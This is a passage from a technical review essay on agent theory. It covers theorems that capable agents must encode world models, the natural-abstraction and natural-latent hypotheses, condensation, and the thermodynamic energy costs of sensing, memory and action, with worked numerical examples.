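Longer goals barely improved the models recovered from the least experienced agents. This makes sense, because an agent that acts sensibly on false beliefs reveals those beliefs, and more questions cannot correct them. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of the agents, yet the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. But each agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure and gives no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

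The goals in the proof are also unnatural. A choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in ten pushes covers all 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, showed that choices between two sequences are enough. An agent might choose between getting the door to open once and having it stay shut several times in a row. If the door opens with probability p = 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (0.24). From those two choices, an observer can infer that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318. The theorem therefore applies to less general agents than Richens and colleagues assumed, and the error in the estimate also shrinks faster as the sequences get longer.

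### Agents that choose at random

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never randomises and that it does reasonably well on every goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) drops both assumptions and requires only low regret on average across the test goals. Regret here is the gap between the agent's chance of success and the best achievable chance, as a fraction of the best achievable chance.

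The argument starts with a choice between two bets that win with probabilities u₁ and u₂. If the agent takes the worse bet with probability w, its regret is

δ = w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂).

Suppose the bets win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the agent's regret is 0.06. Then w = 0.06 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.08. As a check, an agent that takes the worse bet 8% of the time wins with probability 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.752, which is 6% less than 0.8.

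Low regret therefore limits how often an agent makes the wrong choice, but only when one bet is clearly better. If the bets win with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always takes the worse one has a regret of less than 0.04. Nayebi sets a margin γ and treats a bet as clear if the better side wins with probability at least 0.5 + γ. For clear bets, the probability of a wrong choice is at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). With a margin of 0.25, the better side of a clear bet wins at least 75% of the time, and c is 2/3.

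Nayebi turns prediction into a series of such bets, using the same choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes. A randomising agent has no single switching point, so the observer adds up its probabilities of choosing "more than k" for every k from 0 to the number of attempts N, subtracts one half and divides by N. A perfect agent facing the stiff door chooses "more than k" for three values of k, which again gives 0.25.

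Errors in this estimate have two main sources. Near the median the bets are close, so the agent may choose either side at little cost. Further away the bets are clear, and regret limits the wrong choices. Averaged over all transitions, the error is at most

t/√N + (average regret)/c,

where t = √[(1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)], if we ignore terms of order 1/N. With a margin of 0.25, t is about 1.73. If average regret is 0.02, the bound is 0.173 + 0.03, or about 0.20, for 100 attempts. For 10,000 attempts it is 0.017 + 0.03, or about 0.047.

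More attempts reduce only the first term. The second stays at 0.03 however long the goals are. A larger margin would lower it, but never below the average regret. This limit comes from the weaker assumption, because an agent can do well on average while being badly wrong about a few transitions. Richens and colleagues assumed some competence on every goal.

Cifuentes extended the original theorem to randomising agents in a different way, keeping the requirement that the agent do well on every goal. The proof works only if δ is below one half, because an agent can get at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a fair coin whenever it faces two incompatible options. Such an agent's choices carry no information about the environment.

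### Agents that cannot see everything

Real agents rarely observe the full state of their environment. Suppose a light at the start of a maze signals to a rat which side of a later junction has food, and the light is right 75% of the time. The junction looks the same either way. A rat that remembers and follows the light finds the food 75% of the time. A rat whose memory is the same after either light finds it at most 50% of the time on average, so its regret is at least 1 − 0.50/0.75, or one third.

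Nayebi proved a general version of this for pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite clear bets. If an agent's memory fails to tell the histories apart in a share q of the test cases, its average regret is at least qc/2, where c depends on the margin, a measure of how clear the bets are. With a margin of 0.25 the bound is q/3, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 can confuse the histories in at most 6% of cases. Good performance therefore requires some memory. Similarly, *E. coli* needs its receptors' record of recent conditions because a single sugar reading doesn't show whether the concentration is rising or falling.

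Exact probabilities are harder to recover from an agent with a partial view. An agent that bets on an event reveals only that it considers the event more likely than not, since it would make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The observer varies the lottery's chance and notes when the agent changes its choice. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.02, the bound rises to about 0.21.

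Cifuentes kept goals that refer to the environment's true states and concluded, more surprisingly, that even an agent that receives the same observation everywhere must know the transition probabilities. The agent can satisfy the proof's goals by moving at random for as long as necessary, so only its first choice, between the two options, requires knowledge. It could achieve a goal without ever detecting its success. Cifuentes notes that the result no longer holds if goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if slow success counted for less. Nayebi's tests concern future observations, so they are a better guide to what an organism with limited senses would need to know.

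None of these methods recovers counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a lamp. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp lights, and the buttons make no difference. In another, the coin toss decides which button lights the lamp. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both versions, so an agent would have no reason to act differently between them. But if someone presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first version and not in the second. Nayebi used an example of this form to prove that even perfect knowledge of what each action tends to cause doesn't determine what would have happened under a different action.

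Causal knowledge can also be incomplete when two features of the environment always change together. An agent may then predict both correctly without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues show that this is enough for pursuing new goals in a familiar environment, but that coping with changes to the environment itself requires knowing the direction of causation.

### How much a single goal requires

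Many natural agents, such as bacteria, do not accept goals from outside. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) studied agents with a single fixed goal, to maximize a reward that depends on the state of the environment. They asked how many bits of information an optimal policy carries about the environment, for an observer who initially knows nothing about the transition probabilities.

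The information an optimal policy carries about its environment, in bits, is the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. With three states and two actions there are 2³ = 8 possible policies, and an optimal one carries three bits. The proof relies on symmetry: swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and learning which of the eight is optimal narrows the possibilities to one eighth. The result is the same for almost any reward function, and whether the agent discounts future rewards, averages them or adds them up over a fixed period.

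An optimal policy contains much less information than a full world model. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, an optimal policy carries about 46 bits. Describing that environment fully takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy provides about one fortieth of a bit per probability. A system that pursues one goal perfectly can lack information about nearly everything that doesn't affect its choices.

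Writing the policy down as a list of 20 actions also takes exactly 46 bits. All the information in the list is about the environment, but the agent could be nothing more than the list. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent. Their result applies only to perfectly optimal agents that don't randomise and have no memory, and they leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

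### Does an agent need agent-like parts?

The agent structure problem is whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal parts of one, such as a model of the world, a representation of its goals and a process that uses both to choose actions. Harwood and colleagues describe the need for a world model as one component of this problem. The theorems only partly solve that component, because the agent may not use the information that an observer can recover from its behaviour.

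A programmer who knew the 20-state environment could write an agent that passes all the tests in the proof by Richens and colleagues without making any predictions. There are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 attempts for each, the tests require about 200,000 first moves, which the programmer could store in a table. A second table, with 400 entries, would give the agent a route back to any state. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from this agent's choices, but if the agent received a goal not in the table, it would have no way to work out what to do.

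The table fits the definition of a world model used here, since it contains information that predicts how the environment responds to actions. A defender of the theorem could therefore call it a world model in an awkward notation. However, it doesn't let the agent plan for a new goal, which is the main reason for expecting capable agents to have models. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

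The table becomes impractical if the agent has to handle every goal. With 20 states and five actions there are 100 state–action pairs, and a goal can accept any set of them. That gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets for a single subgoal, far more than any computer could store. An agent that handles all of them must compute its answers, and consulting a model is an obvious way to do that, so there is good reason to expect real general agents to have something more like a working model. But this argument assumes limited memory, which none of these theorems do, and it doesn't rule out a large collection of separate shortcuts.

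The theorems also imply only that an agent must model what its tasks test. If no task depends on the colour of a door, an agent can treat red and green doors as the same and still have no regret, but it will be unprepared if colour starts to matter. The proofs about general agents use tests that cover every transition in the environment, whereas evolution and training test only what happens to come up. To apply the theorems to an animal or a trained network, researchers would first need to know which distinctions its past tasks rewarded.

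Nayebi derives two further results that seem to be about internal organisation. The first is "informational modularity", which means that if the tests fall into separate groups, an agent with low regret must keep the distinctions that each group requires. A single undivided memory could keep them all, so the agent need not have separate modules. The second is that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tests must have the same memory states, apart from how those states are labelled. This assumes that neither agent remembers anything beyond what the tests require. Brains and neural networks probably remember more, and the theorem places no limit on how much their additional memories differ.

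This work hardly addresses the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes, and Nayebi give the agent its goal as an input, and Harwood and colleagues fix a reward function in advance. None of them shows that an agent must represent its goal separately from its knowledge, or that it must search through possible plans.

Experimenters can investigate these questions in neural networks by finding internal activity that seems to represent some feature of the world, altering that activity, and checking whether the network then acts as if the feature had changed. The theorems give them a reason to look for such activity, because a network computes its choices from its internal activity, so any information in the choices must also be there. But the theorems do not predict where in the network that information will be or what form it will take.

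## Theory: abstractions that any observer would find

The theorems about world models take the environment's states as given, but a squirrel has to work out what to count as a state. It deals with trees, branches and other squirrels, all made of vast numbers of atoms, and ignores nearly everything those atoms do. People's goals are about large objects too. *Natural Abstractions* (Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, 2023) points out that people value things like apples and music, so human values are not directly a function of quantum wavefunctions. A science of agents therefore has to explain why agents divide the world into these objects and not others.

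An abstraction is a summary of a system that leaves out most of its details. It is natural if many different observers would arrive at it because of how the system behaves. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth hypothesises that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away", and that a wide range of minds converge on roughly the same ones. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because their effects on the air fade into noise before they reach the mouse.

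Chan and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims that people often conflate. The first is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The second is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that an observer could get from many different parts of a system. For example, an observer could tell how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but couldn't tell the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch. Redundancy alone can't explain which abstractions people learn, though, because nobody has a concept for three times the gear's speed plus twice its temperature, which is just as redundant as the speed alone.

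### What survives in a box of gas

The 2025 update to *The Plan* works through the standard example, a gas in a sealed box. Suppose an observer knows every molecule's direction to one part in 10²⁰, and each collision makes the error ten times larger. After 20 collisions, the observer can no longer tell which way any molecule is going. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so 20 collisions take a few billionths of a second.

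Collisions pass energy between molecules, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Soon these three quantities are all that still help anyone predict the gas. The best prediction is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which gives the share of molecules at each speed and depends only on the temperature. A superintelligent observer, or an alien with different senses, could do no better, because any real observer starts with some uncertainty and the collisions amplify it.

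This argument is about the gas and hardly mentions the observer, so it is good evidence that at least some abstractions are natural. But it assumes the observer wants to predict the gas's state after a short delay. Someone who cared only about the next collision could still use the details.

Wentworth's telephone theorem generalises the example. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the first player whispers yes or no, with equal probability, and each listener mishears one time in ten. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original message, the second has 0.32, and the tenth has less than 0.01. The amount never rises, because each player knows only what the previous player whispered, and it can't fall below zero. It must therefore level off, so far down the line, any information that remains must pass from each player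 to the next almost perfectly.

In this game, no information gets that far. But if every player also correctly repeats which language the message is in, that information will reach the end of a line of any length. In the gas, successive moments correspond to the players and the total energy to the language.

Chan and colleagues wrote out a formal proof of the theorem but thought that Wentworth had overstated its significance. The theorem describes only what remains in the limit of infinite distance, which would exclude most useful concepts. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. A theory of ordinary concepts needs to cover moderate distances, where only some of the information has been lost.

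### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that isn't observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations, such as an illness that explains a set of symptoms. If X₁ and X₂ are two parts of a system, a latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once an observer knows Λ, the parts are independent. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
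- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an exact example using a toy language. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and two words are then drawn independently, each equally likely to be either of the topic's two words: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Either drawn word is enough to identify the topic, which satisfies redundancy. Once the topic is known, the first word gives no information about the second, which satisfies mediation. The topic is therefore a natural latent of the two words. A complete record of both words would satisfy only mediation, because neither word determines the other, while a variable that never changes would satisfy only redundancy.

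The redundancy condition is much older than this research. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) recounts that in 1973 Gács and Körner asked for the highest-entropy variable that someone could compute from either of two variables alone. In the toy language that variable is the topic, and it accounts for all the dependence between the words. Real cases rarely work out so exactly. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree nine days in ten. Either report at one station can still occur with either report at the other, so the only variable that someone could compute with certainty from either report alone is a constant. A constant can't account for the dependence between the reports, so the stations have no exact natural latent.

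For this reason, the useful version of the definition allows small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, in two batches of 1,000 flips. The share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) ≈ 0.015,

so either batch alone gives the bias to within about 0.015.

The bias also explains why the batches resemble each other. An observer who considers every bias equally likely starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty about the number of heads in the second batch. Seeing 600 heads in the first batch reduces this to about 6.5 bits. An observer who knows that the bias is 0.6 has about 6 bits of uncertainty, whether or not they have seen the first batch.

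Mediation therefore holds exactly, but redundancy holds only to limited precision. If we round to the nearest tenth, practically every batch gives 0.6, but if we round to the nearest hundredth, only about a quarter give 0.60, and two batches will usually disagree. Rounding more coarsely improves redundancy but weakens mediation, since a coin whose bias rounds to 0.6 might have a bias of 0.56 or 0.64, and both batches would reflect the difference. Longer batches lessen this tradeoff because they can still agree when we round more finely.

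### Translating between two agents

Two agents can make identical predictions while using quite different concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent, Alice, can guarantee that her concept is a function of another agent's concepts, whatever concepts the other agent, Bob, happens to use. Their theorem has three assumptions:

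- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, so they assign the same probability to every combination of values. They may disagree about everything else.
- They divide this part of the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, so it fully explains the dependence between the two parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is a natural latent.

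The toy language shows why a natural latent is enough. Suppose Alice's concept is the topic. Bob's latent variable must then determine the topic too. If he could know its value and still be unsure whether the topic was animals or tools, he would learn the topic from the first word, and that would help him predict the second. That can't happen, because the two words are supposed to be independent given his latent variable.

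No condition weaker than redundancy guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latent variable. Bob's variable could be a copy of X₁, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. It could equally well be a copy of X₂. Alice's concept must be a function of whichever one he chooses, so each part alone must determine it, as redundancy requires. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's concept determines the other's.

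The theorem also has an approximate version. If mediation through Bob's latent variable holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy of Alice's holds to within ε₂ bits, Bob's latent variable determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's concept is whether a batch of 1,000 flips contains mostly heads or mostly tails, and Bob's is the bias. Two batches rarely have different majorities unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, so on average one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Mediation is exact, so the bias determines Alice's concept to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who guesses the majority from the bias will be wrong at most about 6% of the time.

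The assumption of equal predictions is strong. A geologist and a child looking at the same cliff expect different things behind it, so the theorem doesn't apply to those expectations. It may apply to their predictions about what will happen if a rock falls off.

The conclusion is also weaker than the word "translation" suggests. If Bob memorises the first word, Alice's topic is a function of what he knows, but he need not have any concept of a topic. Chan and colleagues had already raised a related problem with such theories. Some scrambling procedures are easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse, so a scrambled message contains all the information in the original in a form nobody can use. Similarly, a concept could be a function of an AI system's internal states without anyone being able to compute it from them.

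Wentworth and Lorell have also used a weaker form of redundancy that is easier to look for in data. It requires only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from the other. In 2025 they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an attempted proof that wherever an approximate latent of the weaker kind exists, one of the stronger kind exists with a comparable error. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after working through the proof for about 20 hours. Wentworth and Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, so researchers can search for the weaker kind and know that a latent of the stronger kind exists too.

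### Condensation

A natural latent is a single summary of everything the parts share, but human concepts come in layers. For example, a spaniel is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation describes how to arrange concepts in such layers.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible. Ordinary data compression is bad at this because it mixes everything together, so a clerk has to unpack the whole file to answer one question.

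Kirchner counts the bits in a three-word text in the toy language. One bit specifies the topic and each word adds one more, so the whole text contains four bits. Suppose a visitor asks about the first two words, which together contain three bits.

| How the notebooks divide the information | Bits fetched |
|---|---|
| Each word in full in its own notebook | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook tagged with all three words, one further bit per word | 3 |
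| Topic in a notebook tagged only with words 2 and 3, so word 1's notebook repeats it | 4 |

The second arrangement has the lowest possible cost for this question and every other. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. His main theorem is that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same data approximately correspond. Each concept in one is approximately a function of the matching concept in the other, together with the broader concepts above it. Kirchner also computed the cost for concepts extracted from small language models, but did not test whether different good arrangements agree.

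In *A summary of condensation*, Gillen and Chiang (2026) proved that Wentworth and Lorell's agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Any approximate natural latent also gives an approximate condensation, with up to twice the error. But condensation can describe more structure than natural latents can. Gillen and Chiang's example has 36 points in four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has separate concepts for the centre of each group and the centre of each cluster. Condensation works well in this example because even one point gives a fairly accurate idea of where its cluster is.

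Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose three lamps switch on and off at random, except that an even number of them is always on. Any two lamps are independent, so no pair has anything in common to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks hold three bits, but the lamps contain only two, because any two lamps determine the third. Demski adds that the theory leaves out how much computation the clerks do, and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial.

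*Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat's list of open problems, includes finding less artificial examples. One existing example has hidden dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. The biases are good concepts because each die affects many observations. A picture of a tree is harder because we might want one concept for the tree's overall shape and another for the shape of each branch, but a large branch is also a big part of the tree. Eisenstat's cleanest theorem requires concepts to differ clearly in scope. In cases like the tree, each concept in one arrangement may correspond to a few concepts in another, rather than match one exactly.

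### What the theory still lacks

Later work has addressed some of the criticisms that Chan and colleagues made in 2023. They objected that the theorems concerned infinite limits and that several claims had only rough proofs. *Natural Latents: The Math*, a later post, describes approximation as a major missing piece, and the 2025 theorem has an explicit error bound for finite systems. Condensation partly addresses another of their objections, that the mathematics defined only one undivided summary of a system and did not cover separate concepts such as speed and temperature.

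They also criticized the definitions for depending on how someone divides a system into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both near +10 or both near −10. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so this information is redundant. A physicist might instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the gap between them. Only the midpoint then indicates the side, so the redundancy is gone.

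Wentworth replied that physical influence is local, which gives agents a strong reason to divide the world into small neighbouring regions. This seems right for a box of gas, though physicists often find midpoints and gaps useful too. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already divide the world in the same way, so it does not settle the question.

The December 2025 update to *The Plan* lists further gaps. The first is that natural latents indicate what information agents will share but not how they will represent it. Wentworth and Lorell noticed that most technical diagrams, such as circuit diagrams, consist of boxes joined by lines, and asked whether all good high-level descriptions can take this form. One commenter suggested that people can't follow many interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, for example, because it would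 need too many arrows. If the commenter is right, the form of these diagrams reflects the limits of human minds and not how the world is organised.

The theory also doesn't explain where high-level laws come from. It can identify energy, particle number and volume as the quantities that matter in a gas, but it doesn't yield the law that connects them to pressure. Nor does it provide a way to generate a realistic arrangement of molecules in one small region from those quantities.

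The theory is least developed on how learning systems store what they find in the world. Wentworth and Lorell expect singular learning theory to be part of the answer. A commenter objected that its basic version describes a learner that considers every possible solution, while real training improves one network in small steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place, training could find it only by luck, in a time that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If training could instead assemble the solution from useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the time would grow exponentially only with the size of the pieces. So two systems could encounter the same natural abstraction, and only one might ever learn it.

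No one has yet proved a selection theorem showing that evolution or training favours natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect one. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the dependence between two parts, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one part from the other should tend to use it. This is plausible, but the hypothesis is mainly about which concepts real systems learn, so it needs to be tested by experiment.

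### Love, humour and other hard cases

A reader of the 2025 update accepted that natural abstractions exist but expected exceptions for concepts that depend on a particular kind of mind. Love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but much less so for an AI system. The way people's values would develop if they learned more and reflected further may also depend on how human minds work. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that abstractions depend on the observer.

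People's values have large effects on the world, so any system that predicts human behaviour needs some concept of them. Someone with no sense of humour could learn to predict what makes an audience laugh. But two observers who agree about every joke told so far could still disagree about a new kind of joke, and the theorem guarantees nothing once their predictions differ. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing for trees and gases than for values, which matters for plans to align an AI system by locating human values among its concepts.

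The same reader thought that Wentworth and Lorell had tried to build a general theory from a handful of examples, a mistake Francis Bacon blamed on the followers of Aristotle. A particular tree and the category "tree" seem to be very different sorts of concept, yet the theory treats both as natural latents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, for instance, treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. Another commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many different things.

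The translation theorem holds for any system that meets its conditions, but the claim that everyday concepts meet them rests on examples. The worked examples are mostly gases, coins and dice, whose statistics are unusually simple. The everyday concept "dog" fits the conditions less neatly. Someone can learn a lot about dogs from meeting one, but if they had met only a chihuahua, they would be badly wrong about how big dogs are. Wentworth and Lorell intend to check their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which is the right response to this objection. Progress may be slow, since Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

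## Theory: the energy cost of sensing, remembering and acting

In the theories so far, an agent can store a world model, or a summary of its surroundings, without using any energy. Real agents keep their memories in physical things, such as the chemical marks on a bacterium's receptors, so thermodynamics limits what they can do.

The best-known limit is due to the physicist Rolf Landauer. A memory that holds one bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it means leaving it in the same state whatever it held before. The memory's entropy falls by one bit, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. The memory must therefore release heat of at least

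k_B T ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cells deal in slightly larger amounts. One molecule of ATP, the fuel that drives most of a cell's machinery, releases enough energy to erase about 28 bits.

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, not to having it. An agent can in principle copy a bit into a blank memory at almost no cost, if it does so slowly enough, but it has to pay when it clears the memory to use it again. The bound also works in reverse. A memory in a known state is a source of free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and letting one known bit become random can yield up to k_B T ln 2 of work. (Variational free energy, which measures how badly a model fits an observation, is a different quantity.)

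### Memory that does not help prediction

*The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) examines how much energy a system needs to carry information about a changing signal. Suppose a receptor molecule has two shapes, and the sugar around it is either plentiful or scarce. One shape has lower energy when sugar is plentiful, and the other when it is scarce. Heat jostles the molecule, so its shape matches the sugar level only 90% of the time. At each step, the sugar level changes with probability 0.1.

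The molecule's memory, I_mem, is the mutual information between its shape and the current sugar level, which is 0.53 bits. Its predictive information, I_pred, is the mutual information between its shape and the next sugar level. The shape matches the next level 82% of the time, so this is 0.32 bits. The average energy wasted as the signal changes is

W = k_B T ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred).

Here the difference is 0.21 bits, so the molecule wastes about 6.1 × 10⁻²² joules per step. If the sugar level changed at random half the time, the molecule's shape would predict nothing, and the waste would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the level never changed, there would be no waste.

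The loss occurs because, when the sugar level changes, a molecule that matched the old level is suddenly in its high-energy shape. The change has done work on the molecule, which gives off heat as it settles into the other shape. The settling wastes some energy too, so the formula gives only a lower bound on the total. In this example the total is about 7.3 × 10⁻²² joules per step, if the molecule has time to settle completely between changes.

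Still and colleagues concluded that any system that keeps a memory of its environment and wastes as little energy as possible must be predictive. This is similar to the claim that competent agents need world models, but it doesn't require the system to have a task. The conclusion applies only to systems that meet both conditions. A pebble that doesn't respond to sugar has no memory of it, so it wastes no energy in this way. A cell may do better with a wasteful sensor that responds quickly, because efficiency is only one of the traits that evolution favors.

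### When actions change what an agent senses

The result assumes that the system does not affect the signal. This is false for a swimming bacterium, whose next sugar reading depends on where it swims. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, model an agent and its environment as two channels with memory that pass a physical token back and forth. The agent senses the state of the token it receives and acts by changing that state. The environment then turns the new state into the one the agent senses next.

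The agent can extract work by taking a token whose state it can predict and making it random. In units of k_B T ln 2, the most it can extract per round is, on average,

H(A|M) − H(S|M),

where S is what the agent senses, A is its action and M is its memory. The work capacity of an environment is the highest rate that any agent could achieve there.

Suppose first that actions have no effect, and the environment produces a sequence of 0s and 1s in which a 1 is always followed by a 0, while a 0 is equally likely to be followed by either. Two thirds of the symbols are 0s, so an agent without memory has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about each one and can extract at most 0.08 units of work. An agent that remembers the last symbol has 0.67 bits of uncertainty on average and can extract 0.33. Fiderer and colleagues proved that in all environments of this kind, the most efficient agents predict as well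 as their memory allows. These agents also act completely at random and keep no record of their actions.

This changes when there is feedback, meaning that the agent's actions affect what it senses. In another environment, the agent always senses 0 after action 0, and senses 0 or 1 with equal probability after action 1. The best strategy is to choose at random, taking action 0 about 71% of the time, and then forget the choice. The table compares an agent that does this with one that makes the same choices but remembers them.

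| Agent | Uncertainty about its action (bits) | Uncertainty about what it senses (bits) | Work per round (units of k_B T ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets its action | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Remembers its action | 0 | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The agent that remembers predicts better, but it has to spend work instead of gaining it. Making a token random yields work only if the agent keeps no copy of the result. An agent that predicts perfectly in this environment can at best avoid spending any net work, by always choosing action 0. No amount of memory lets an agent be both as predictive and as efficient as possible in this environment.

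This does not contradict the theorems about world models. The efficient agent forgets what it has just done, but its design still reflects how the environment responds to actions, and the calculation doesn't count the energy that knowledge requires. The proof shows only that some environments force a choice between prediction and efficiency. Fiderer and colleagues varied the strength of the feedback in one family of environments and found numerically that the two conflicted at every intermediate strength, but not when actions had no effect on the environment or controlled it completely. All of these agents operate at constant temperature under ideal conditions, and their only aim is to extract work. Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future research.

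### How close real systems come to the limits

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose measuring an agent's efficiency in bits per joule. They measure learning by how many bits of information about the environment the agent's internal state has gained. Landauer's bound then suggests a limit of 1/(k_B T ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K.

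The limit assumes that the agent reuses a finite memory, that its own entropy doesn't change on average from one cycle to the next, and that the energy accounting covers everything the agent uses up. Takahashi and Hayashi give a counterexample for cases where the accounting is incomplete. If someone supplies the agent with blank memory, it can copy in any number of bits while giving off almost no heat, but this leaves out the energy needed to prepare the blank memory.

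Takahashi and Hayashi measure control by empowerment, the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will later sense. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment. They suggest a limit of about the same size for empowerment per joule, but offer it as a yardstick, not a theorem.

Present AI systems are far from these limits. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, trained on the same text. They estimate that the larger model took an extra 4.4 billion joules to train and would save about 450 million bits in compressing a text of a billion tokens (words or parts of words). That is about 0.1 bits per joule. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, since a text twice as long would double it, but a model can't contain more information than its parameters can hold. Even at a generous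 32 bits each, Pythia 1B's roughly one billion parameters could hold fewer than five bits per joule of training energy. The thermodynamic limit is about 10²⁰ times higher, so it has no practical influence on how such systems learn.

Ribosomes, the parts of cells that read genetic instructions to build proteins, come much closer to Landauer's bound, within a factor of ten according to an estimate cited by Fiderer and colleagues. Energy may also constrain very small swimmers. *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle* (Cocconi, Mahault and Piro, 2026) analyses a model particle that swims at constant speed. An internal pointer tracks the best direction at the particle's current position, and the particle turns to follow the pointer. The energy used for swimming, sensing and steering can therefore be calculated separately. If the best direction is the same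 everywhere and sensing is fast, the energy used for sensing vanishes, but steering still uses energy because the particle keeps turning to follow random errors in the pointer. The paper also finds a tradeoff between saving energy and staying close to a target.

For a larger animal, the minimum energy needed to acquire information is negligible. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) imagine a hamburger containing a million joules that is equally likely to be in either of two places, when an animal has time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit increases the energy it obtains by half a million joules on average, while acquiring that bit of information requires a minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

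These bounds hold for anything that processes information, with or without goals, so we can't infer an agent's goals from its minimum energy cost. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a toy example in which one program learns the bit that determines the right action and another memorises an irrelevant bit. Djordjevic calculates the same minimum energy cost for both.

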